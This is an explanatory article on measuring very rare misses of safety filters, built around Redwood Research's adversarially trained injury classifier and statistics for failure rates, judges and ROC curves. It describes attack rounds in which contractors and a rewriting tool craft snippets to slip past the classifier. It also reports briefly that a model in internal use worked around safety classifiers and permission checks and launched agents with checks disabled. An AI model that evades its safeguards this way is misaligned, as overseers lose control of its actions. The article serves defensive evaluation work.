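# Measuring Very Rare Failures in Adversarially Trained Classifiers

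## The filter, the threshold and the rare miss

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. Developers of language models use classifiers as filters. The classifier scores the language model's output for harm, and the system withholds the output if the score is too high. Every filter lets some harmful text through, and anyone who relies on one needs to know how often. Researchers can easily measure this for a mediocre filter by having people label a few thousand random outputs and counting the mistakes. A very good filter makes so few mistakes that the same procedure finds almost none, so researchers may be unable to show that months of work improved it.

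Filters of this kind now guard some of the most capable public models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The system flags 0.05 percent of real traffic, while its 2025 predecessor had a refusal rate of 0.38 percent. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5, all the company's recent frontier models have had classifiers that block chemical and biological misuse, and Fable 5 adds others that hand flagged requests to a weaker model. The measurement problem is easiest to see, though, in an older and much smaller project.

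### The injury filter

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, built a filter for fan fiction. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that was given three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth in which no one was injured. The researchers used fictional injuries as a stand-in for failures that would be catastrophic even if they happened only once. They chose injury because people can recognise it without special training and small models can learn it reasonably well. No program can decide automatically whether a sentence involves an injury, so people had to supply every label. Redwood Research later said it had originally aimed for a system that, as far as its builders could tell, never produced an injurious continuation, but the project did not achieve this.

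The system's generator is GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team trained further on stories from fanfiction.net. Its classifier is a DeBERTa V3 model with 304 million parameters, which reads the prompt and proposed continuation together and returns a score between 0 and 1. Both models were modest in size in 2022 and are tiny by current standards. The system uses rejection sampling, which means it discards any continuation that scores above a chosen threshold and draws another. If 100 draws fail, it outputs nothing.

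Contractors needed a definition of "injury" that they could apply thousands of times. Their instructions were to take the most natural reading of the text and answer yes if the continuation introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury already in the prompt was worse than a reader would have expected. The harm had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted.

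### Misses, false alarms and what gets through

From here on, a positive is a harmful item. A *miss*, or false negative, is a harmful item that the classifier accepts as safe. A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier rejects. Suppose a generator writes 10,000 continuations and people label all of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Classifier rejects | Classifier accepts | Total |
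|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 245 | 5 | 250 |
| Harmless | 1,950 | 7,800 | 9,750 |
| Total | 2,195 | 7,805 | 10,000 |

The *false negative rate* is the share of all harmful items that the classifier accepts, here 5 out of 250, or 2 percent. The *false positive rate* is the share of all harmless items that it rejects, here 1,950 out of 9,750, or 20 percent. A user of the system sees only accepted text, and so cares most about the *failure rate after filtering*, which is the share of accepted items that are harmful. Here it is 5 out of 7,805, about 0.064 percent, or one output in 1,561. Without the filter it would have been 2.5 percent.

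The three rates fit together in one formula. If a share $h$ of the generator's outputs is harmful, and the classifier has false negative rate $m$ and false positive rate $f$, then the share of accepted outputs that are harmful is

$$\frac{hm}{hm + (1-h)(1-f)}.$$

The $h$ in this formula is easy to forget. Put the same classifier behind a generator that writes something harmful a quarter of the time, and the failure rate after filtering rises from 0.064 percent to about 0.83 percent, although the classifier is no worse than before. (For a system that redraws, the formula is exact only if every prompt has the same chance of yielding an acceptable continuation. Real prompts differ, so a careful estimate has to weight them.)

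Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, since fewer items score beneath it. This reduces misses but produces more false positives. Suppose a stricter setting in the invented example cuts the misses from five to one and raises the false positive rate to 30 percent. The false negative rate is then 0.4 percent, and the failure rate after filtering is about one in 6,800. This large apparent improvement rests on a single miss, and a second batch of 10,000 might easily contain none or three.

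### Three rounds of attack data

Redwood trained its first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt with its continuation. In a random sample of fan fiction, only about 2.4 percent of continuations contained an injury. The team therefore used hand-made rules to raise the share in the training data to 10 percent, for instance by looking for "sliced" near a word like "sword" and away from a word like "bread". Where a contractor answered "Unsure", the team trained the classifier to treat the snippet as injurious.

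This kind of enrichment finds more of the injuries that somebody has thought of, but a classifier tends to miss the ones that nobody thought of. If those are rare enough, they never appear in ordinary training data, so training never corrects the misses. Adversarial training tries to get around this. People or programs search for inputs on which the model fails, the developers add those inputs to the training set and retrain, and the search begins again on the new model. The developers hope that if the attacks cover enough of the ways the model can fail, few will remain. In much of the machine-learning literature, an "adversarial example" is an existing input with a tiny change that flips the model's answer, but Redwood's attackers could write whatever they liked.

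There were three rounds.

1. Contractors typed prompts and continuations into a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet once the score fell below 0.05, provided they believed that it described an injury. This gave 1,492 manual examples.
2. GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased the contractors' snippets, changing names and details but keeping the events. The team discarded each paraphrase that the classifier already rejected and carried on until every snippet had five to ten accepted ones, for a total of 12,514.
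3. Contractors rewrote snippets with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and, at a click, offered replacements ranked by how far each would lower it. This round gave 4,904 rewrites.

Only about a third of this material consisted of failures. Other people labelled the snippets and found injuries in 46 percent of the manual training examples, 21 percent of the paraphrases and 62 percent of the rewrites, or roughly 6,350 of the 18,910 snippets. The rest were mostly harmless texts that the classifier had correctly accepted.

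To see what each round contributed, Ziegler and colleagues compared four classifiers. The baseline had only the initial story data, the second added the manual examples, the third also added the paraphrases, and the fourth had every type of data. All four trained on 166,210 snippets. The researchers removed a random initial snippet for each adversarial one they added, so that an improvement could not come simply from having more data. Even the fourth classifier's training set was only about 11 percent adversarial. Each classifier was the best of 25 training runs that differed in learning rate and random seed.

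### Choosing the threshold

A system that redraws can use a very strict threshold if most stories have many acceptable fourth sentences, since rejecting a harmless one requires little more than another draw. The researchers therefore looked for the lowest threshold at which readers would hardly notice the filter.

The team first collected human judgements that they could reuse. For each prompt, contractors compared between 4 and 100 pairs of continuations from the unfiltered generator and picked the better of each pair or called it a tie, which counted as half a win for each side. The team could then test any threshold without new judgements by keeping only the continuations that scored below it and calculating how often those had won. A win rate of 50 percent means that the filter does not reduce quality. The team chose the lowest threshold for which the lower bound of the 95 percent confidence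 interval stayed above 48 percent.

The thresholds, chosen for their effect on the output, were scores of 0.0017 to 0.0021 (0.17 to 0.21 percent). The values themselves mean little, because a score is not the probability that the text contains an injury. The classifiers were trained on far more injuries than the generator normally writes, which alone would tend to push scores up.

The team then directly compared one filtered continuation with one unfiltered continuation for each of 5,000 ordinary prompts, counting the filter as the loser if 100 draws had produced nothing acceptable. The filtered text won between 49.2 and 49.6 percent of the time, depending on the classifier, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. For the classifier with the paraphrases, the top of the interval is just below 50 percent, so the filter probably did reduce quality, but only very slightly.

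The readers did not see how much text the filter rejected. At these settings the classifiers rejected about a quarter of all harmless snippets. During generation they rejected between 50 and 60 percent of the proposed continuations, partly because prompts that keep producing rejected text account for most of the draws. Ziegler and colleagues credit much of the system's reliability to this strictness and doubt that every task would allow it.

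Their doubt looks justified for chatbots, where users see the false positives and a filter that rejected a quarter of harmless requests would be unusable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes conservatively tuned safeguards that sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. That was still enough to annoy people. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, asking "What is protein?" sent the user to a weaker model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives.

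In the Redwood project, contractors gathering training data could submit anything that scored below 0.05, but the finished filter rejects everything above roughly 0.002. A snippet scoring 0.03 therefore went into the training set as a successful attack, although the finished filter would have rejected it. The looser limit let contractors produce many more examples but, according to an earlier draft of the paper, risked making them less like the failures the strict filter would actually have.

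### Why a miss that never appears in testing matters

The simplest reason to worry about failures too rare to show up in testing is scale. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a developer who can pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely but then deploys a model that produces hundreds of millions. If one output in 100,000 is a failure, a test of 50,000 random outputs has about a 61 percent chance of containing no failures, but 200 million outputs from the same system will contain about 2,000. That doesn't matter if each failure is a mildly unpleasant sentence in a story, but even one would be unacceptable in the settings the project was meant to represent.

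Even low failure rates produce failures in large deployments. When Anthropic monitored internal use of its model Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and launching other agents with those checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. These were cases of model misbehaviour rather than filter misses, but a test of a few thousand completions could easily have included none.

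A classifier's measured failure rate applies only to the source of text it was tested on. The Redwood team tested on sentences from a generator trained on only a small part of a story archive, taken in alphabetical order of file name, so Alex Rider stories were overrepresented in its training data. On sentences from a different generator, or from stories in another genre, the failure rate might be similar or much worse, and there is no way to tell which from the original test.

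Some changes of source are deliberate. People who want harmful output look for weak spots, and once they find one they can reuse it and tell others, so an input that almost never occurs by chance may become common within days. They have a strong incentive to do this when the filter is all that separates the public from a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model; safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. An earlier version, Fable 5, returned to the market in July 2026 with a new classifier, after a technique for bypassing its safeguards had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that the new classifier blocked this technique in over 99 percent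 of cases. A false negative rate of just under 1 percent might be excellent for random traffic, but someone who can keep trying, and whose attempts succeed or fail independently, would get through about once in every hundred tries.

### The better the classifier, the less there is to count

There is good reason to reduce the rate of misses as far as possible, even after ordinary tests stop finding any. But developers also need misses to measure improvement. If they make a classifier ten times more reliable, they need ten times as many labelled examples to see the same number of failures. If the labelling budget stays the same, each real improvement makes the next one harder to detect.

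Redwood tested four classifiers on a fresh random set of 100,033 labelled snippets. The worst missed three injuries, and the others, including the baseline, missed two each. These results are consistent with adversarial training having had no effect, halved the failure rate, or made it somewhat worse. Contractors using the rewriting tool needed about twice as long to find a miss in the final classifier as in the baseline, so the training had changed something, but the test set was too small to show whether it had also made failures rarer on ordinary stories.

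## Defining and counting failures in a random sample

Naive sampling means drawing outputs at random from the source of interest and counting the failures. Someone must first decide whether each output is a failure. A few wrong decisions barely change the measured rate when failures are common, but if a test of 100,000 outputs yields two failures, one wrong decision changes the rate by half.

### Labelling the injuries

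Redwood's contractors counted a continuation as a failure only if it included a new or worsened injury that had started by the end. A continuation that stopped with a sword in mid-swing didn't count, however obvious the outcome.

More than 100 people labelled snippets for the project, though 25 of them supplied over 95 percent of the labels. Ziegler and colleagues report that labellers had to show they understood the task by getting ten snippets right, as judged by Redwood's staff. To reduce bias, the team did not tell them where a snippet came from. In the training set, 89 percent of snippets had only one label, but two people labelled every snippet in the test set, and a more trusted labeller broke the tie if they disagreed.

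They disagreed on 391 of the 100,033 test snippets, or 0.39 percent. The baseline classifier had only two known misses in the test, so there were almost 200 times as many disagreements as misses. If two labellers make mistakes independently, they disagree about twice as often as either one is wrong, so a single labeller would have mislabelled roughly 195 snippets. If in only a tenth of those cases the labeller saw an injury in a harmless snippet that the classifier had accepted, a test with single labels would have reported about 20 spurious misses in addition to the two real ones.

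The second label removes most of these false misses. It does not help when a text misleads both readers in the same way, and an injury that both readers and the classifier miss is never counted.

Another weakness of the test labels is that labellers of the random test set had to choose between yes and no. They could answer "Unsure" for the training data, but a miscommunication with the labelling company left that option out of the test. Ziegler and colleagues also removed it for the adversarial test examples, for consistency, and found that many borderline texts were labelled yes. The random test set probably contains some borderline texts labelled yes as well.

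### Four misses, one clear injury

In the test, the four classifiers wrongly accepted only four different snippets between them. The researchers reread each snippet and gave their own opinion.

| What the continuation implies | Classifiers that missed it | The researchers' opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A character called Alex has died | Baseline, with manual examples, with paraphrases | Clearly an injury |
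| Somebody had a past life, and so must have died | All four | Technically an injury, but far from a direct description |
| Logan did not look well when a friend last saw him | Final | Probably an injury or illness, but he could have been drunk |
| After a fight, someone will have to stay for a few nights | With manual examples | Arguably worse injuries than expected, but other readings are plausible |

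Only one of the four misses is a clear injury. On the official labels, the baseline and the final classifier have two misses each. If only the clear injury counts, the baseline has one miss and the final classifier has none. That difference rests on a single sentence about Alex, so it doesn't show that adversarial training succeeded. But it does show that a reasonable change in the definition can move the result by as much as the improvement the test was meant to detect.

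The broad definition made sense for training, where the team wanted the classifier to be cautious, but it suited the test less well. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the paper's first author told Filan he wished the team had tested against a narrow definition of injury and trained on a wider one, so that the difference gave a safety margin. Redwood Research later suggested counting only injuries that the continuation describes vividly.

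A narrower definition should produce fewer disputes about labels, but it would also leave fewer failures to count. The test found only four misses, and none of them describes an injury vividly. If the definition had required a vivid description, the test would probably have found no misses for any classifier.

### When the judge is wrong more often than the filter

A *judge* is the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers who need very many labels often use a language model instead. Judges can miss failures or flag outputs that are fine. When failures are rare, most of the error in the failure count comes from these false flags.

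If a million filtered outputs have a true failure rate of 3 in 100,000, 30 of them are failures. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the clean outputs produces about 1,000 false flags. Even if it also catches all 30 failures, 97 percent of the outputs it flags are clean. Reporting the share of flagged outputs as the failure rate would overstate the true rate by a factor of 34.

If the judge's error rates are known, there is a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of failures that the judge flags, and $e$ the share of clean outputs that it flags. The share of all outputs that it flags is then

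$$p = s\theta + e(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also does, gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - e}{s - e}.$$

The correction fails if $s = e$, because the judge then flags failures at the same rate as other outputs and the formula divides by zero. But it can also fail for a judge that looks very good. Suppose the judge above catches 90 percent of failures. It flags 0.1027 percent of the outputs, and with the exact value of $e$, 0.1 percent, the formula gives the right answer, 3 in 100,000. If the researchers instead estimate $e$ as 0.095 percent, the formula gives 8.6 in 100,000. If they estimate it as 0.105 percent, the result is negative.

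How much human labelling would it take to know $e$ well enough? Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate. In the notation used here, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{e(1-e)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-e)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs that only the judge has labelled, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of clean and harmful outputs that people have labelled too, in order to measure the judge's errors. More judge labels shrink the $n$ term cheaply. The $m_1$ term almost vanishes, because $\theta^2$ is about one in a billion. That leaves the uncertainty about false flags.

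With 100,000 clean outputs labelled by people, the standard error of the corrected rate is still about 11 in 100,000, nearly four times the rate itself. Reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would take about 12 million human labels. At a failure rate this low, people could reach the same precision without a model judge by labelling only about 300,000 random outputs and counting the failures.

Other ways of combining the two kinds of label avoid this absurd result but don't help much. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares the correction with the PPI++ estimator. PPI++ starts from the share of failures that people found in their own sample, then adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's flag rates on the large sample and on the one people labeled. The multiple is chosen to reduce the variance. The more closely the judge's labels correlate with the human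 ones, the more this helps. In this example, the correlation is so weak that even unlimited judge labels would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 2 percent.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small set that has both kinds of label with a much larger set that has only the judge's, but it uses constrained maximum likelihood. A constraint on the judge's false-flag rate would help here only if it kept the rate well below 3 in 100,000, and a researcher who could guarantee that would have little need for a correction.

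Developers may only want to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests this by comparing the judge's flag rate with a limit adjusted for the judge's mistakes. If the limit on real failures is $\alpha$, the limit on flags is $e + (s-e)\alpha$. For a limit of 3 in 100,000 and the judge above, this is 0.1027 percent. A filter that never failed would still have a flag rate of 0.1000 percent. The test has to distinguish between these two rates, and with few human labels to calibrate the judge, it becomes too conservative to pass many filters whose failure rate is below the limit.

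All of this assumes that the judge has the same error rate on the calibration text as on the text it is judging. That is unlikely for a filter's misses, which are harmful texts that one model has already failed to catch. A judge that catches 90 percent of ordinary injuries might catch far fewer of the ones the filter missed.

Comparing two systems is riskier still, because researchers may calibrate the judge only once, to save labels, and use the result for both. Fiedler tried this with two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. He summarised the judge's quality as $J = s - e$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. One judge had a $J$ of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. He found that shared calibration could produce a high-confidence estimate that the better model was the worse one.

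Fiedler recommends checking $J$, and how much it changes between systems, before trusting a corrected comparison. The judge in the injury example has a $J$ of about 0.9 and would easily pass the first check. But when failures are rare, even a very small difference in the judge's error rates between systems can distort the comparison. If the judge wrongly flags 0.100 percent of one filter's clean outputs and 0.095 percent of another's, the difference is 5 in 100,000, which is larger than the failure rate itself.

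In practice, people can check whatever the judge flags. In the example, they would read 1,030 outputs instead of a million, and their checks would remove the false flags. Failures the judge missed would remain unknown, so this selective labelling gives only a lower limit on the number of failures unless people also check a sample of the unflagged outputs. A capable model might also write harmful text that its judge does not recognise. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) lists its method's dependence on a model judge as a limitation.

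### Two misses in 2,447 injuries

Redwood's test used human labels throughout. To build it, the team took random four-sentence passages from the story archive, this time without selecting for violence. They kept the first three sentences of each passage as the prompt and had the generator write a new fourth. Of the 100,033 resulting snippets, 2,447 were labeled injurious.

The observed false negative rate is 2 out of 2,447 (0.08 percent) for three of the classifiers and 3 out of 2,447 (0.12 percent) for the one trained with manual examples but no paraphrases or rewrites. The usual textbook interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is not useful with counts this small. For two misses, it runs from below zero to about five misses.

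An exact binomial interval avoids this by asking which true rates are compatible with the count. Its upper end is the rate $p_U$ at which two or fewer misses would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{2447}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{2447-k} = 0.025.$$

For 2 misses out of 2,447, the 95 percent interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.01 percent to just under 0.3 percent, so its upper end is about 30 times its lower end. The lower end is the rate at which two or more misses would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. For 3 misses, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.36 percent.

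The baseline and the final classifier had two misses each. If the two counts are treated as independent, they are compatible with the final classifier being anywhere from 14 times better than the baseline to 14 times worse. That range is too wide to support a statement as definite as the one in Redwood Research's retrospective, which said that adversarial training "didn't reduce the random failure rate".

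The baseline and the final classifier scored the same snippets, so a paired comparison is also possible. Only snippets that one accepts and the other rejects help show which is better. Both classifiers missed the snippet about the past life. Only the baseline missed Alex's death, and only the final classifier missed Logan's poor health, so one snippet favours each.

If the classifiers were equally good, each snippet that only one of them missed would be equally likely to have been missed by either. Even if the same classifier missed all such snippets, there would have to be at least six for the result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The two-sided probability is $2 \times 0.5^5$, or 6.25 percent, for five snippets and 3.1 percent for six. The baseline missed only two snippets, so this test could not have shown that the final classifier was better even if the final classifier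 had made no mistakes.

### From misses to the failure rate after filtering

These rates describe how the classifiers handle unfiltered text. Estimating the failure rate after filtering by dividing the misses by the number of accepted snippets gives too little weight to dangerous prompts.

Suppose a system receives only two prompts, one about a picnic and one about a battle, each half the time. The classifier accepts every picnic continuation but only one in ten battle continuations, and one in 100 of the accepted battle continuations contains an injury it missed. In a test set with 1,000 continuations of each prompt, the classifier accepts 1,000 picnic continuations and 100 battle continuations, including one miss. Dividing misses by accepted continuations gives a failure rate of 1 in 1,100, or 0.09 percent. But in use, the system draws continuations for each prompt until the classifier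 accepts one. Half its outputs are therefore about the battle, and one in 100 of those contains an injury, so the real failure rate is 0.5 percent.

Ziegler told Filan that on a prompt where most continuations involve injuries, the system might need 20 draws before the classifier accepts one, and each draw is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury.

The solution is to weight each accepted snippet by how hard its prompt is to answer. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the classifier accepts a random continuation of prompt $x$. Because the system redraws until something passes, it outputs any acceptable continuation with its original probability divided by $a(x)$. Write $c(x,y) = 1$ if continuation $y$ is harmful and $A(x,y) = 1$ if the classifier accepts it, with both equal to 0 otherwise. The failure rate after filtering is then an average over ordinary, unfiltered snippets:

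$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A(x,y)\,c(x,y)}{a(x)}\right].$$

This is convenient, since unfiltered snippets are exactly what the test set contains. To estimate $a(x)$, the team drew 100 more continuations of the prompt and recorded the share that the classifier accepted. No labels are necessary for this step, so it costs only computing time. A prompt with 40 acceptances out of 100 gets a weight $w(x)$ of $1/0.4 = 2.5$. The estimate is the weighted share of accepted snippets that are harmful:

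$$\hat F = \frac{\sum_{\text{accepted}} w(x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum_{\text{accepted}} w(x)}.$$

In the example, the battle continuations have a weight of 10, and the estimate is $10 / (1{,}000 + 100 \times 10)$, or 0.5 percent, as it should be. (Ziegler and colleagues print the sums as running over the whole test set. That would count every rejected injury as a failure and give a rate above 2 percent, so the sums must cover accepted snippets only.)

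The team could instead have labelled the outputs of all four filtered systems, which would have needed no weights. Ziegler told Filan that this would have taken four times as many labels, whereas one set of unfiltered snippets served every classifier. He admitted that the team had already collected the labels when it realised that the simple calculation was wrong.

| Classifier | Misses | Exact 95% interval for the false negative rate | Estimated failures per 100,000 filtered outputs | Bootstrap 95% interval |
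|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0.01% to 0.29% | 3.0 | 0 to 7.0 |
| With manual examples | 3 | 0.03% to 0.36% | 4.9 | 0 to 10.0 |
| With paraphrases | 2 | 0.01% to 0.29% | 3.4 | 0 to 8.0 |
| Final | 2 | 0.01% to 0.29% | 2.2 | 0 to 5.6 |

The apparent improvement of about a quarter, from 3.0 to 2.2, comes entirely from the weights. Both classifiers had two misses and accepted nearly the same number of snippets, so without weights both would come out at about 2.7 in 100,000. The weights of the accepted snippets should add up to roughly the size of the test set, so the baseline's two misses must have had a combined weight of about 3.0 and the final classifier's about 2.2. This means the baseline happened to fail on prompts that were somewhat harder to answer.

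### Why the error bars are too short

The team used the bootstrap to calculate intervals for the filtered failure rate. This method treats the sample as if it were the whole population. A program draws prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size, and then recomputes the estimate. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

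With two misses in the original sample, a resample contains none about 13 percent of the time, which is why the lower end is zero. Taken literally this is impossible, since a classifier that has failed twice does not have a failure rate of zero. (It would be possible if both labels were wrong, which for the final classifier's two misses is not a silly idea.)

The upper end is the more serious problem. A resample can repeat the misses the test found but cannot include any it did not find. Even if all weights were equal, this would make the interval too short. With two misses, 97.5 percent of resamples contain five or fewer, whereas the exact method allows a true average of up to 7.2.

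The weights, which ranged from 1 to 100 in Redwood's sample, make the problem much worse. One additional miss on a prompt with a weight of 100 would have added about 100 in 100,000 to the estimate, more than 30 times the baseline's total, and a miss with a weight of 20 would have added 20 in 100,000. The test set happened to contain no such miss, so resampling could not produce one. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the true error bars are probably wider because the sample may have lacked a few misses with high weights.

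Those misses are also the most worrying. A high weight means that the classifier rejects nearly everything the generator writes for that prompt, usually because the scene is violent. The few continuations it does accept there probably include a higher share of injuries than usual.

The weights are estimates. If the true acceptance rate is 1 percent, 100 draws might easily produce zero, one or three acceptances, and the weight changes with that number. The limit of 100 draws also means that no prompt's true weight can exceed 100. Ziegler and colleagues describe the estimator as slightly biased for these reasons. That bias is probably unimportant compared with the uncertainty from having only two misses.

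### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose that a better classifier had gone through the test without a single miss. Its failure rate would still not be zero, and there is a simple way to calculate how high it could be. If each output fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ outputs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

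$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100,000 outputs without a failure, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With one failure, the upper bound rises to 4.7 in 100,000, and with two it rises to 6.3.

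A stricter definition of injury would have achieved little. Suppose that neither of the final classifier's two misses counts, because neither is a clear injury. The classifier accepted about 73,700 harmless snippets, so if we ignore the weights, the rule gives an upper limit on its failure rate of 3 in 73,700, or about 4 in 100,000. That is higher than the 2.2 in 100,000 that the team estimated with both misses included.

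A developer who plans to produce 200 million outputs and wants the expected number of failures to be below one needs a failure rate below 1 in 200 million. To establish that by random sampling, the developer would have to label 600 million outputs and find no failures. A deployment of any size requires a random test sample three times as large.

### The cost of detecting a halving

Developers often want to know whether the last round of adversarial training helped, which is a more modest aim than proving that a filter is safe. Suppose the failure rate after filtering is $p_1 = 3$ in 100,000 with the old classifier and $p_2 = 1.5$ in 100,000 with the new one. How many outputs from each would they need to label to detect the improvement?

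The standard calculation requires two choices. One is the significance level, here 5 percent, which limits how often the test reports a difference that does not exist. The other is the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, here 80 percent. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. For rates this small, the number of outputs per classifier is approximately

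$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.000045}{0.000015^2} \approx 1.57 \text{ million}.$$

The expected counts confirm this. Among 1.57 million outputs, the old classifier should produce about 47 failures and the new one about 23.5. The difference is 23.5, and its standard deviation is the square root of the total, $\sqrt{70.5}$, or 8.4. The difference is therefore 2.8 standard deviations, which is the required 1.96 plus 0.84.

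Redwood's test set was about a sixteenth of that size. At these failure rates, the old classifier would average three misses and the new one 1.5. If the two classifiers' misses are independent, the chance of a significant result in favour of the new one is about 2 percent. The team found no improvement on ordinary stories, but that is almost no evidence against one.

Labelling 30,000 random snippets would have cost the project about $10,000, or 33 cents each. At that price, the 1.57 million labels for each classifier would cost roughly $520,000, and the whole comparison just over $1 million. These estimates are rough because Ziegler and colleagues had no data on hourly pay, as another company managed the labelling. If 33 cents buys only one label per snippet, labelling everything twice would also double the cost.

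Developers can reduce the cost of labeling by having both classifiers score the same unfiltered snippets, as in Redwood's test, so that one set of labels serves for both. The saving depends on how much the classifiers' misses overlap. If they have no misses in common, the comparison still takes about 1.57 million snippets, but the developers pay for them only once. In the best case, the new classifier misses only snippets that the old one also misses, and about 530,000 snippets are enough. A sample of that size should contain about eight snippets that only the old classifier misses, and it has an 80 percent chance of containing at least the six needed for a significant result. (These figures again ignore the weights.) People also don't need to label snippets that both classifiers reject, which saves up to another quarter of the cost.

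Larger improvements take fewer labels to detect. If the new classifier were ten times better, about 355,000 labels for each classifier would be enough. Researchers can also use ROC curves to compare the classifiers at looser thresholds, where they make more mistakes.

If the old failure rate is already 3 in a million, detecting a halving takes 15.7 million labels, costing more than $5 million, for each classifier.

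## Comparing classifiers with ROC curves at strict thresholds

Comparing classifiers at looser thresholds requires no extra labels, because researchers can apply any number of thresholds to a test set that is already labelled. They usually show the results as a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of harmful items a classifier catches against its false positive rate.

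### How to build and read the curve

To draw the curve, a researcher scores every item in the test set, picks a threshold, and calculates the shares of harmless and harmful items that score above it. These shares are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of one point. In the invented batch of 10,000 continuations, the first threshold rejected 20 percent of the harmless ones and 245 of the 250 harmful ones, so its point is 20 percent across and 98 percent up. The stricter threshold gives a point 30 percent across and 99.6 percent up. Lowering the threshold moves the point along the curve from the bottom left, where the classifier accepts everything, to the top right, where it rejects everything. Random guessing follows the diagonal, and a perfect classifier's curve passes through the top left corner.

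The true positive rate is a share of the harmful items and the false positive rate is a share of the harmless ones, so the ROC curve does not depend on how common harmful items are. Researchers can add harmful items to a test set without moving the curve, as long as the new items are as hard to catch as the old ones.

Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

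### Redwood's four curves

Ziegler and colleagues plotted 20 thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.1, each about 44 percent higher than the one before. The thresholds they had chosen for their filter fall a little below the middle of these 20, and the loosest threshold plotted is roughly 50 times higher. They saw no meaningful difference between the four classifiers, even at the loosest thresholds.

| Classifier | Chosen threshold | False positive rate (95% interval) | Injuries caught |
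|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.00174 | 25.5% (25.3 to 25.8) | 99.92% |
| With manual examples | 0.00208 | 27.0% (26.7 to 27.3) | 99.88% |
| With paraphrases | 0.00174 | 27.8% (27.5 to 28.1) | 99.92% |
| Final | 0.0018 | 24.5% (24.2 to 24.8) | 99.92% |

The final classifier's point is further left than the others and at least as high, so it looks slightly better. The horizontal difference from the baseline is well supported, since the final classifier rejected about 1,000 fewer of the 97,586 harmless snippets. But each point's height depends on only two or three misses. If the team had loosened the baseline's threshold until it also rejected 24.5 percent of the harmless snippets, its number of misses might have risen by one or stayed the same, and neither result would have meant much.

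Twenty points that lie close together on the curve provide overlapping evidence, not 20 separate pieces of it, because an injury that scores below one threshold is missed there and at every looser one. A single odd snippet can therefore shift a long stretch of the curve.

### A tenfold improvement that nobody would see

Suppose better training cut the baseline's false negative rate tenfold, from 0.08 to 0.008 percent, at a false positive rate of 25 percent. This would be a large gain for a filter guarding against something catastrophic. On the ROC plot, the true positive rate would rise from 99.92 to 99.992 percent, or about 0.07 percentage points. If the plot is 1,000 pixels high and its vertical axis runs from 0 to 100 percent, the curve would move by less than one pixel at that point.

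The AUROC also barely reflects improvements at strict thresholds. Thresholds at least this strict all lie to the right of the 25 percent mark, where the baseline's curve is within 0.08 percentage points of the top. A classifier that caught every injury there would add at most $0.75 \times 0.0008 = 0.0006$ to the area.

The test set is also too small. It has 2,447 injuries, so the curve moves in steps of 0.04 percentage points, and the tenfold improvement is smaller than two steps. A classifier with an actual false negative rate of 0.008 percent would miss an average of 0.2 injuries in this test, so it would usually score 100 percent, as would a classifier with a rate ten times lower.

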